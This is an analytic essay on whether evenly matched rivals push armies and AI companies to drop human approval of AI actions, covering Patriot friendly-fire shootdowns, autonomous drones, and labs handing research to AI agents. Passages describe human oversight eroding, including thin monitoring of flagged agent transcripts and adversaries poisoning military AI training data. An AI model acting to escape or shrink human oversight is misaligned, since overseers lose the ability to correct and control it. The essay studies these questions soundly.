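# Competitive pressure to expand AI autonomy when opponents are evenly matched

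## What parity, autonomy and human control mean

Armies, trading firms and the teams that defend computer networks all use software that can act without waiting for a person, and they have to decide how often to let it do so. A common worry in writing on AI and conflict is that rivalry puts pressure on them to allow it more often, and that this pressure is strongest when the rivals' systems are about equally good.

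Suppose two armies face each other across a border, each with an air-defence system to shoot down the other's missiles and aircraft. Their radars, computers and interceptors are about equally good. One commander's system can spot an incoming missile and work out how to hit it. She can set it either to wait for an officer to approve the shot or to fire unless the officer stops it. She cannot count on better equipment, and saving the seconds that approval takes may be the only advantage she can still gain, so she considers the second setting. Would she be less tempted if her system were clearly better than the enemy's, or clearly worse?

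The Patriot, a US Army air and missile defence system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must approve each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, explains why crews moved from the first to the second. Aircraft often leave time for a person to assess an ambiguous radar track, and the Army's original guidance was to keep the automatic mode off. Ballistic missiles leave very little time. Course slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list flight times of three to four minutes for one Iraqi missile, the Al Samoud, and six to seven for another, the Al Hussein. Crews first used the automatic mode in combat against an Iraqi Scud in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came to rely on it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British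 Tornado and a US Navy F-18. A commander therefore faces a safety-performance trade-off, because the automatic mode makes her more likely to stop a missile but also more likely to kill her own side's pilots.

### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe such settings by where a person stands relative to "the loop", the cycle of decisions from noticing something to acting on it. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take the action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene in time. The Patriot's switch moves the crew from in the loop to on the loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a 2020 Senate hearing at which General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command that guards North American airspace, argued for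 the same move in other American systems on grounds of speed.

The Pentagon uses a narrower test, sorting weapons by who selects the target. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines three categories, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) pairs them with the loop terms.

| Loop term | Pentagon category | What the person does | Example |
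|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Selects the target, or a specific group of targets | Switchblade 600 attack drone |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Activates the system, watches, can halt an attack | Patriot in automatic mode |
| Out of the loop | Autonomous | Activates the system, which then selects and attacks | Harpy anti-radar drone |

The Switchblade 600 is a small drone that dives into its target and explodes. Operators largely piloted its earlier versions, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, but onboard software could keep the drone on a selected target after the radio link dropped. Such software, which steers a drone over the last stretch without a link, is called terminal guidance. The weapon remains semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. The middle row covers many weapons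 besides the Patriot. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) groups the Patriot with the Phalanx gun and the Aegis system, both naval defences, as weapons that can under defined conditions pick and engage targets without a person firing each shot. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, searches a wide area for enemy radars and, as the think tank CNAS (2018) describes it, detonates on one without human approval.

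The pairing is approximate. The Pentagon's "autonomous" category includes operator-supervised weapons, so the label alone does not show whether a person can still stop the weapon. The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous also depends on how tightly the operator has specified the target. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, while a model of tank is only a class. The Harpy counts as autonomous because its operators choose a class of target (radars) and an area. A harder case, from Just Security, is a hypothetical swarm of drones sent against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have since scattered, and if the swarm hunts them down one by one, it is unclear whether anyone selected those targets.

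DiNapoli would drop the loop terms because which one applies depends on how one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop for deciding how to drive the car, but on the loop for deciding how much distance to keep from the vehicle in front. The complaint is fair, but naming the decision first mostly resolves it. For example, when nobody can recall a homing missile after launch, a human is still in the loop for choosing the target but not for the missile's final turn.

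Naming the decision also matters in practice. After the Tornado, Patriot units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Commanders had in effect restored the approval step. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to ready. The officer meant only to prepare, but the order approved a shot, and the system fired a missile that hit the F-18. It is unclear from Hawley's account whether the officer had forgotten or never known that the units were in automatic mode.

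Autonomy here means how much freedom people give a machine. Like parity and human control, it doesn't measure how clever the machine is. Another article in Just Security distinguishes this sense of "autonomy" from a second one, which refers to the machine's complexity. A tripwire acts without human involvement, for example, while a far more sophisticated system may need a person's approval before it acts.

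A human-control rule is any law, directive or policy that fixes what part a person must play. Such a rule may not require a human in the loop. The Pentagon's directive, which the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update, calls only for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and world leaders keep citing a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so its three categories cover only weapons, whereas the loop terms apply just as well to a trading algorithm or a program that disconnects infected computers.

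### Permission, speed and resources

Granting a system autonomy means letting it take a step that previously needed a person's approval. This decision does not depend only on what the system can do. The American company Anduril says its Altius drone can carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator in the field still had to make the final decision on each attack. An army could drop that requirement without buying new equipment.

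Rivalry may also lead a side to make its system faster, by cutting the time it spends waiting for people, or to give it more resources (computing power, money, or access to data and equipment). Claims about "more autonomy" often do not distinguish speed and resources from permission, although any of the three can increase without the others.

The Harpy has permission to attack without human approval but no particular need for speed. It loiters until a radar appears, so saving an operator a few seconds would make little difference. In a 2025 US Air Force exercise that DiNapoli cites, AI shortened the sequence from detection to strike without being given that permission. The exercise's stated purpose was to find out how machines could support the human making the decision, not replace that person.

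The Pentagon is putting more resources into autonomous warfare, but neither the added money nor the new headquarters it plans lets any weapon fire without an approval it needed before. The clearest example is the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up in late 2025 with $225 million. The request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. That is about 240 times as much, though a request is not yet an appropriation. The new four-star headquarters is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027, with the mission of building and sustaining unmanned forces quickly and cheaply, according to a memo of November 30, 2026, that Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

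They may still make such permission harder to refuse later. CSIS counts three to six people behind each small piloted drone that hits a target in Ukraine. An army that buys hundreds of thousands of drones but cannot find enough crews for them has a reason to let the software do more, whoever the enemy is. So a large budget is weak evidence that people are already out of the loop, and somewhat better evidence that someone will soon propose removing them.

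### What counts as parity

Parity means that rival AI systems are about equally capable at the contested task, so that neither side expects to win on quality alone. Two rivals can be close on one task and far apart on another. Ukraine and Russia both have software that fuses sensor feeds and coordinates drones. CSIS reports that Russian military theorists have called Ukraine's version, Delta, a clear Ukrainian advantage, and that Moscow is hurrying to build an equivalent. CSIS also judges Russia closest to the goal of drones that find and strike targets by themselves. By this account, the two armies are not at parity on either task, although both have AI for each.

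Equal numbers do not amount to parity. Two armies with a thousand drones each are badly mismatched if only one side's drones can navigate under jamming. Larger numbers can make up for lower quality, so a side with worse software may still expect to win the battle.

Parity describes the two sides' capability at a given moment, not what either will do about it. It is therefore different from a stable balance, in which neither side gains by changing what it does. Two sides with equal air-defence systems may be unstable if whichever drops its approval step first gains an edge. Very unequal rivals can be stable, for example when the weaker one can still do enough damage to deter the stronger one from attacking.

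Outsiders have great trouble observing how autonomous a weapon is. Governments disclose little. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior American officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons. Manufacturers describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. A weapon may also do less in the field than it could, as the Altius did, so its behavior in combat shows how much autonomy policy allows rather than how much the machine is capable of.

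Even after a drone has been used in combat, it can be unclear whether it was fully autonomous. A United Nations report on the war in Libya described attacks by the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputed this. Accounts of Russia's V2U drone are also inconsistent. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, while the CSIS paper states in one passage that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

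The commander in the opening example also has to rely on an estimate of the enemy, because she sets the switch before the missiles fly. She will feel whatever pressure equality brings if she wrongly believes the two systems are equal, but not if they are equal and she believes she is far ahead. Believed parity may therefore matter more than real parity in explaining a grant of autonomy. American officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors choose to, and in practice that depends on what Washington thinks its competitors are doing. Real capability still decides who wins, and a side that keeps losing will presumably revise its beliefs.

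How much weight she should give to parity depends on two other features of the contest. One is decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Parity makes a lead of a few seconds very valuable only when decisiveness is high. Suppose turning the switch makes her system slightly faster than an otherwise equal opponent. If luck, weather and supplies settle most engagements, her chance of winning might rise from 50 per cent to 51. If the faster side nearly always wins, it might rise to 90.

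The other is enmity, which is how much worse off a side is if its rival wins than if it wins itself. Two friendly laboratories racing to develop the same vaccine have little enmity, since the loser gets the vaccine too, so they can let a person check every step. A commander who would lose a city if defeated has a great deal, and may accept a risk to her own aircraft that the vaccine researchers would consider absurd.

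### Competition and closeness

The claim that competition drives AI autonomy is separate from the claim that it does so more strongly when competitors are evenly matched, though evidence for the first is often treated as evidence for the second.

The Patriot shows how easily this happens. Crews switched it to automatic under the threat of enemy missiles, and that pressure resembles the opening example, but Iraq was not the military equal of the United States in 1991 or in 2003. Hawley calls its Scuds crude. The crews moved towards automatic because a missile would land within minutes, and a missile from a much weaker army lands just as soon. The episode is good evidence that an opponent can pressure people into giving up the approval step. It does not show whether a closer opponent would have pushed them further, because there was no second war, against an equal, to compare it with.

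A fair test of the effect of parity must compare evenly matched rivals with unequal rivals who are competing just as hard at the same task, with the same time to react and about as much to lose. Otherwise, a difference in any of these conditions could explain the result. A study that compares having rivals with having none can only test the effect of competition in general.

The comparison should also look at both sides of the unequal pair. The more capable side may feel safe enough to keep its people in the loop. The weaker side may gamble on AI autonomy because it expects to lose otherwise, and if weaker sides gamble more than equals do, the danger is not greatest when opponents are evenly matched. It would help to know what each side believed about the gap at the time, and whether it gave its AI systems more permission, more speed or only more resources.

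Withdrawals of authority should also be counted. After the F-18 shootdown, the US Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley remarks that this effectively removed the Patriot from the fight, and that luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot. The Air Force might have found that order much harder to give if the enemy had had as many good missiles as it did.

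## The case that evenly matched rivals push humans out of decisions

Several writers on AI think competition will push people out of lethal decisions even if no army wants this, though senior American officers commonly say that people should stay in the loop. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, calls the tipping point a "battlefield singularity", which he described in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025 as the point where combat becomes too fast for people to respond. Hendrycks (2023) made a broader argument, covering companies as well as armies, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, made a similar forecast in the college's journal War Room and concluded that the United States should reach that point early.

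Their combined argument has five steps. Only the first is about rivals being evenly matched, and these writers focus mostly on the other four.

### 1. Equal systems cancel out, so the result depends on what is left

Dropping human approval can change who fires first only when the difference in speed between the two sides' systems is smaller than the time approval takes. Suppose two air-defence systems each need four seconds to detect a target and aim, and an officer's approval takes six more. A commander who drops approval fires six seconds before a rival who keeps it. If the rival's system needs fifteen seconds instead of four, the commander can keep her officer, fire after ten seconds and still be first, even if the rival drops approval.

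This is probably the best reason to think that parity matters, but it weakens as machines get faster. If one system needs 10 milliseconds and the other 40, the first is four times as fast, but waiting six seconds for human approval would delay either side far more than the 30-millisecond difference between them. Very unequal rivals would then be almost as tempted to remove human approval as equal ones.

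Another objection to the premise is that when both sides' machines are equally good, time is not the only remaining source of advantage. Scharre himself thinks that in most military revolutions, how well a technology is used matters more than who has it first or who has the best version. In the Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026), published at West Point, the editors warn that speed without judgment creates strategic risk. If two armies have equally good software, the one with better commanders may win, and it would lose that advantage by removing them from decisions.

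Hill and Gerras doubt that human judgment is worth so much. Their opening essay, War Room's *Meat Versus Machines*, borrows three conditions for reliable expert intuition from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman: a predictable environment, repeated practice and prompt feedback. War seldom provides any of them. But war is also hard for machines to learn from. Scharre points out that AI often performs badly outside its training data, and nobody has good data on what a surprise attack looks like. The premise looks sound for missile defence, where time is almost all that is left to compete over, but much weaker for planning a campaign.

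### 2. Human approval costs time

The second essay by Hill and Gerras quotes Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, as saying, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." The essay compares a future command post to an episode of *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they hide chocolates in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster. On a battlefield, sensors and drones would keep producing decisions at a rate the officers could not control, and each late decision would make the next one more out of date.

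Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, make the same argument about AI research in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They use "handoff" to mean companies delegating AI research to AI agents until no human remains in the loop. They cite a finding by the AI company Anthropic that sessions with its model Claude are idle around 80 per cent of the time, waiting for human input.

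Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, shows what such a wait costs. If a share *p* of the total time can go *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Removing the wait altogether makes *p*/*s* zero, so with *p* at 0.8 the speed-up is 1/0.2, or five. A ten-hour session shows the same thing in hours:

| Change | Waiting | Working | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
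| None | 8 hours | 2 hours | 10 hours | 1.0 |
| Software works twice as fast | 8 hours | 1 hour | 9 hours | 1.1 |
| People answer twice as fast | 4 hours | 2 hours | 6 hours | 1.7 |
| Nobody has to answer | 0 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 5.0 |

Even infinitely fast software would make the session only 1.25 times as fast while people still took eight hours to answer.

The law also explains why the pressure grows as automation proceeds. Take a job of ten steps, each of which takes a person an hour and a machine six minutes. Automating the first step cuts the job from 10 hours to 9.1, making it about 10 per cent faster, while automating the last cuts it from 1.9 hours to 1, making it 90 per cent faster. Each change saves 54 minutes, but by the last step the job is much shorter, so the same saving matters more. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that holding back becomes a steadily greater disadvantage,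 most of all where companies think an early lead could become permanent.

The fivefold figure applies to a single session, not to Anthropic's research as a whole. An engineer can leave one session waiting while working in another, so the idle time may not slow the company's work much. Research also includes work that quicker answers don't shorten. If a project takes 30 days, with ten spent on sessions and twenty on training runs, cutting session time by 80 per cent saves eight days and makes the project only about 1.4 times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues themselves call computing power a clear limit on AI progress.

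For soldiers, the more serious objection is that a fast answer may be wrong. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, examined Donovan, an AI system for military planning, and found that it lacked computational and geospatial reasoning. Writers in Military Strategy Magazine, drawing on experiments at Hill and Gerras's own college, doubt that language models are yet suited to operational and strategic planning. Hill and Gerras would answer that the software will improve, which is a reasonable expectation given the pace of AI progress. Until it does, the time staff officers spend checking plans before approval is useful because they may catch the software's errors.

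### 3. Each side expects the other to drop approval

Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors turned to "Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster. Scharre quotes him to show how an army could feel forced into a change it dislikes. A British minister likewise said that adversaries will not care about having a human in the loop.

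How much the expectation matters depends on what each side would like best. A side that most wants to drop approval while its rival keeps it will drop it whatever it expects. The officers Scharre describes are different, because they would prefer that both sides kept people in control. Suppose such a side scores the possible outcomes like this:

- 4 if both sides keep approval
- 3 if it alone drops approval
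- 2 if both drop it
- 0 if it alone keeps approval, and so loses

If *p* is the chance that the rival drops approval, keeping it is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and dropping it is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Dropping it is better when *p* is above one in three. A commander may therefore drop her officer's approval even though she thinks her rival will probably keep it.

The last score depends on how close the rivals are. A side with a large lead can still win if it alone keeps approval, so that outcome might be worth 3 to it instead of 0. Keeping approval is then worth 4 − *p*, which is more than 3 − *p* at any value of *p*. The scores are invented, and the analysis is less careful than in formal race models, but the example shows how parity could make suspicion of the other side a reason to stop requiring approval.

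Hill and Gerras use "simple game theory" to argue that Russia and China will feel compelled to build what they call empowered military AI, meaning AI that makes lethal or other high-stakes decisions amid high uncertainty. They say these countries fear an American technological lead, which is closer to the motive of a country that is behind than one that is evenly matched. Two of their other reasons have little to do with American choices. Shrinking populations leave Russia and China with fewer recruits, and rulers who fear coups would like to depend less on soldiers. If that is right, both countries will automate whether or not American officers keep approving shots, and whether or not the rivals are evenly matched. Hill and Gerras also concede that these governments may share some Western worries about delegating lethal authority. That leaves room for mutual restraint if each side can find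 out what the other is doing, which is hard when permission to fire is a software setting.

### 4. Each small grant looks safe after the last

Hendrycks illustrated this part of the argument in 2023 with a story about companies, and he called the story speculative. In the story, overseers check an AI system's work carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. One firm's system writes good advertisements from detailed instructions for a year, so the firm starts asking it simply for a new campaign based on past successes. Because open-ended tasks need more freedom, the firm may also give the system access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire.

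Small grants of autonomy are now easy to find. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that the number of actions its coding agent, Claude Code, took between human inputs had risen from about 10 to about 20 in six months. An engineer could reasonably accept that doubling and the next one, but five doublings from 20 would bring the agent to 640 actions. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a spectrum of AI use in the American military that starts with tools for gathering data and spotting patterns and runs towards greater autonomy.

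A clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A system that makes a serious mistake in one of every hundred decisions, on average, has about a 5 per cent chance of making 300 decisions without one. The record may also come from easier conditions than combat. An army can use its drones in exercises for years without learning how they behave when an enemy tries to deceive them.

But this can all happen without a rival. Hendrycks's advertising firm would save the cost of checking even if it had no competitors, and a hospital or a tax office could take the same steps. Competition may speed up the steps, but a series of small grants of autonomy is not by itself evidence that competition caused them.

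The premise also depends on nothing visibly going wrong. The Patriot's friendly-fire shootdowns led commanders to withdraw authority they had already granted. Managers can also set limits before an accident. An article from the Modern War Institute calls the gradual slide into letting a machine direct human thinking "minotaur drift". It recommends avoiding the drift entirely in strategy and permitting it at lower levels only by deliberate order. An army that followed this advice would still grant autonomy, but someone would have to decide to grant it and be accountable for that decision.

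### 5. So approval erodes, though neither side wants it to

Scharre expects human control to erode over decades. Machines already control a few narrow tasks, such as a warship's defence against several incoming missiles at once. He imagines their control expanding until thousands of cooperating drones face each other along an entire front. People would adjust the drones' general guidance, as a coach does from the sidelines, but could not intervene in the fighting as it happened. Scharre worries most about escalation, because nobody can pause a war the way a stock exchange can halt trading when algorithms go wrong.

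Hendrycks adds that natural selection could push humans out of decisions without any general choosing it. Selection needs competitors that vary, some means of copying, and differences in success. If companies that give AI more freedom do better, they expand, and others copy them. Copying also makes rivals' capabilities more similar, so how much freedom each gives AI may become one of the few differences left. Selection works best with many competitors and frequent results, so it fits thousands of firms better than two great powers that may never fight each other.

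Hill and Gerras describe how human control could erode inside a single command post while the official rule stayed the same. Officers with too many decisions to make would bundle them, accept the machine's recommendations without proper scrutiny, or change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reached them. Someone who approves a whole batch of strikes at once is formally in the loop but in practice closer to being on the loop. One user of Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza, recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing but a stamp of approval. This account strongly supports the claim that a high volume of decisions can make human approval a formality, but it isn't evidence about evenly matched rivals, since Israel's opponent in Gaza had no comparable system.

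Hill and Gerras's word "inevitable" is too strong, even if all four premises are true. The Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* calls the direction of military automation a human choice and urges the Pentagon to slow programs that displace human skill. Scharre also says that armies can choose how to use the technology, and that keeping people in control probably has value even if AI thinks better than they do.

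Hill and Gerras reply that moral objections have a dismal record of stopping terrible weapons. They want the United States to lead in building empowered military AI and to pursue arms control from that position. In terms of the scores above, such a program would make Moscow and Beijing think America more likely to drop approval, and so give them more reason to drop it first. But Hill and Gerras think governments do better at controlling a military technology once it has spread, especially when both sides of a rivalry have it. If they are right, parity could eventually make human-control rules easier to agree on, even if it had first helped to push people out of decisions.

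### Rival AI developers as a test

AI companies compete hard, do similar work and publish some figures on how much of that work they delegate to AI. If being evenly matched pushes rivals to hand decisions to AI, closely matched companies at the frontier should be doing so at roughly similar rates, or the slower ones should be catching up.

Published figures seem at first to contradict this argument. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Google DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

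Subtracting 88 from 100 gives 12 per cent for Google, less than half of Anthropic's 26, but the two numbers measure different things. Anthropic's covers research and development work and relies on ratings by its own models, while Google's covers code changes. More importantly, the AI "leads" on Anthropic's scale when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. Google might well count such a task as steered by a human, so the definitions could explain some or even all of the gap.

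The share of code that AI writes allows a closer comparison. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI writes more than 90 per cent of the code Anthropic merges. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* gives 75 per cent for Google, up from 25 per cent in October 2024 and 50 per cent by the autumn of 2025. The rivals look much more alike on this measure, although Google's figure comes from a different date and covers the whole company, not just its AI laboratory. But human developers review Google's AI-written code, so this measure doesn't show how much AI may do without approval.

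It is also unclear whether the two companies were evenly matched. In August, Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) described DeepMind as struggling to release models. In October, Cross (2026), in *Google's 77.9% Agent Win vs. NVIDIA's Safety Push*, put Google's Gemini 4 Argon several points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on an independent tester's overall score. If Google was behind, the figures suggest that the leader delegated more than its rival, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the weaker side were making a desperate gamble. A simpler explanation may be that Anthropic delegated more because its models were better at the work. Delegating more may also have helped put it ahead.

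There are signs that falling behind pushed Google towards its agents. TokenFeed's *Google forms elite team to catch up to the AI* describes a memo from Google co-founder Sergey Brin about closing a gap in its agents' abilities, and a separate requirement that every Gemini engineer use internal agents for complex tasks. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that by late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's progress. The article uses that term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so people could still be approving every important step.

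Timing also makes the comparison harder. Anthropic's figure rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, so a rival six months behind on the same path would have a very different figure in any given month. A proper test would apply one measure to both companies over several years and check whether delegation sped up as the gap between their models closed. Nobody has published such a series. For now, there is fair evidence from these companies that competition encourages delegation, but almost none about the effect of being evenly matched.

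They also show that people stop approving individual actions before they give up major decisions. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week as possibly harmful, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that the reviewed transcripts make up about 0.0001 per cent of all agent activity, or less. People still set the overall direction of research and make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model. Anthropic says that Claude does not operate fully autonomously in any part of the work the company measured.

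Amdahl's law would predict this order whatever principles the companies hold. Agents act millions of times a week, so even a short human check on each action would stop the work. A release decision comes up far less often, and a few days of human deliberation add little to the months spent building a model. That delay will matter more if AI cuts those months to weeks. Pistillo and colleagues say the companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028.

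## The case that other causes matter more and that control can hold

Armies might hand more decisions to machines even if no rival matched them in strength. Several analysts attribute military autonomy to radio jamming, a shortage of soldiers and cheap chips. Others accept that rivalry creates pressure to expand autonomy, but think that an army that gives in to it will often lose, or that rules and better design can keep people in charge.

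### Autonomy may spread whoever the enemy is

Once an enemy jams a drone's radio link, its pilot can no longer steer it, and even an army with poor AI can jam. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, CSIS researcher Bondar (2026) writes that Russia is moving towards drones that navigate and choose targets alone because of electronic warfare (the disruption of an enemy's radio signals), the loss of GPS and heavy battlefield losses. Her main example is the V2U drone. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found no components for operator control, but enough computing power to run software that recognises targets. Bondar concludes that the V2U is probably fully autonomous, and says that Russia has kept deploying it despite civilian casualties.

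A pilot can steer a drone through a fibre-optic cable, which Wiggins (2026) notes is immune to jamming, so jamming does not have to lead to autonomy. But autonomous software also helps an army that lacks good pilots. Breaking Defense (2025) points out that a tired, frightened or badly trained pilot will often crash, and that software able to fly the last 100 to 1,000 metres avoids this. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, describes an outnumbered Ukraine that increasingly uses machines to hold its front line. The software can run on small, cheap chips, which suits a drone that flies only once. An army short of people would want such software and machines even against a weaker enemy.

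Some evidence from China supports Hill and Gerras's point that rulers who fear coups may automate. Volpi Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, cites Georgetown University researchers who studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. The researchers suggest that China's leaders want AI partly because they distrust their own officers. More than half of China's top officers have lost their posts since 2022.

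High enmity could also cause much of the pressure to expand AI autonomy that people attribute to parity. In a 2025 interview for Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Bondar said that Ukraine had no regulation limiting military AI because it needed "something very efficient that can kill Russians". A country fighting for its survival would probably think this way whether its software was better than the enemy's, worse or about the same.

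The war in Ukraine is another reason to doubt that being closely matched explains much by itself. The gap between two armies is the same size from either side, so it cannot explain why they make different choices. In the 2025 interview, Bondar judged that Ukraine was ahead in software, yet every branch of its military she spoke to wanted a human in the loop. A year later she judged that Russia had probably fielded a drone without one. Russia might have done so because it was behind. In a formal model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, the laggard takes more risk under some conditions. But less concern about hitting civilians might explain Russia's choice just as well.

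#### Stronger armies against weaker ones

If only competition with a close rival could push people out of decisions, an army far stronger than its opponent should keep people in them. Israel's war in Gaza is a test case. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* reports that Israeli intelligence units used AI to generate more targets in a day than their staff could produce in a year. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes an Israeli intelligence source who said that having a person review every target was "not feasible at all". The Israeli military replied that analysts must examine each target independently.

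Gaza is only partly a counterexample. Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons, and officers still approved the strikes, however briefly. Speed and volume increased, but the system's formal permission to act did not. The American campaign against Iran in 2026 looks similar. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) found that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the airstrikes, mostly through narrow tools that help people process data.

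Libya may be a better counterexample. A United Nations passage reproduced in ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes an offensive near Tripoli in March 2020, in which government forces routed the commander Khalifa Haftar's troops. Drones, including the Kargu-2, then hunted down the retreating troops and their supply convoys. If the Kargu-2s chose their own targets, the winning side let them do so against an enemy already in flight, when it had little need to be faster. But it remains unclear whether they did, and UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* treats the claim cautiously. The government side's victory also doesn't prove that it had much better AI.

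These cases are evidence that human approval can become a formality even without pressure from an evenly matched opponent. They do not show whether such an opponent would have pushed Israel or the United States to drop approval altogether.

#### How parity could still matter

Someone who thinks parity is decisive can accept all these causes and still find support in Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, who argues that superiority slows autonomy and that an equal opponent would speed it up. He identifies eight barriers that slow the American military's use of AI and blames several of them on decades of pre-eminence, which left it with entrenched habits and a slow bureaucracy. He expects a total war with a peer such as China to reduce most of the barriers, partly because officials would streamline their reviews.

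But his comparison changes two things at once. A total war with a peer involves a more evenly matched opponent than a limited war in the Middle East, and also far higher stakes. Perhaps only a near-equal could threaten America's existence. If so, parity is an indirect cause that matters because it raises enmity, and a country could face the same pressure from a weaker enemy with nuclear weapons.

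In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, former intelligence official Aaron Estes thinks that the advantage shifts once AI models are "good enough". According to the article's full title, the fastest military will win the race. If that is right, speed could decide a contest between any two systems that are good enough for the task, and the pressure on people would remain even if one system were much better than the other.

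### An army that removes its people may lose

*Hands on the Trigger*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes the military case for keeping people in the loop. Engineers can trace why an older system such as the Patriot fired, because it follows written rules. Newer systems learn from examples and can fail without warning when conditions change. The Pentagon's Maven software, which finds objects in images, had learned from footage of Afghanistan. When Americans tried to use it to track refugees at the start of the full-scale war in Ukraine, it worked poorly until they added satellite images of Ukraine to its training data.

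An enemy can also cause such failures deliberately. It might tamper with the training data so that the software consistently mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. It might also alter the objects that the software has to identify. Researchers have used a few strips of tape to make image-recognition software misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

ARI expects the attacker to be "a peer intelligence service" with the resources to study a weapon and find its weaknesses. Parity is then largely a reason to keep human approval, because the opponent most likely to tempt a commander into dropping it is also the one best able to fool her software afterward. If an officer approves each shot, the enemy has to deceive the officer as well as the software. Still, an officer with six seconds to decide might not notice that a label on the screen is wrong, and the enemy's software will have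 weaknesses too.

The best evidence that commanders have their own reasons to keep control comes from Ukraine. Bondar told Nover that some drones could already find a target and decide to strike it, but that units did not allow this because there were too many false alarms. In one case the software classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian. Nobody died, but the people involved concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. Bondar said their motive was safety and that Ukraine did not put ethics first.

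The problem persisted. In November 2026, RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* reported that crews rarely, if ever, let their Sky Sentinel gun turrets engage Russian drones autonomously. Users and technicians called the feature immature and blamed a lack of good training data. Remote operators did better. Ukraine has a dangerous enemy and too few soldiers, so these refusals are strong evidence that competition does not lead militaries to replace human operators who still outperform the machine. We can't infer from them what crews will do when the machine is better.

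Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, thinks that in some fighting it never will be. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 27-hour battle in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

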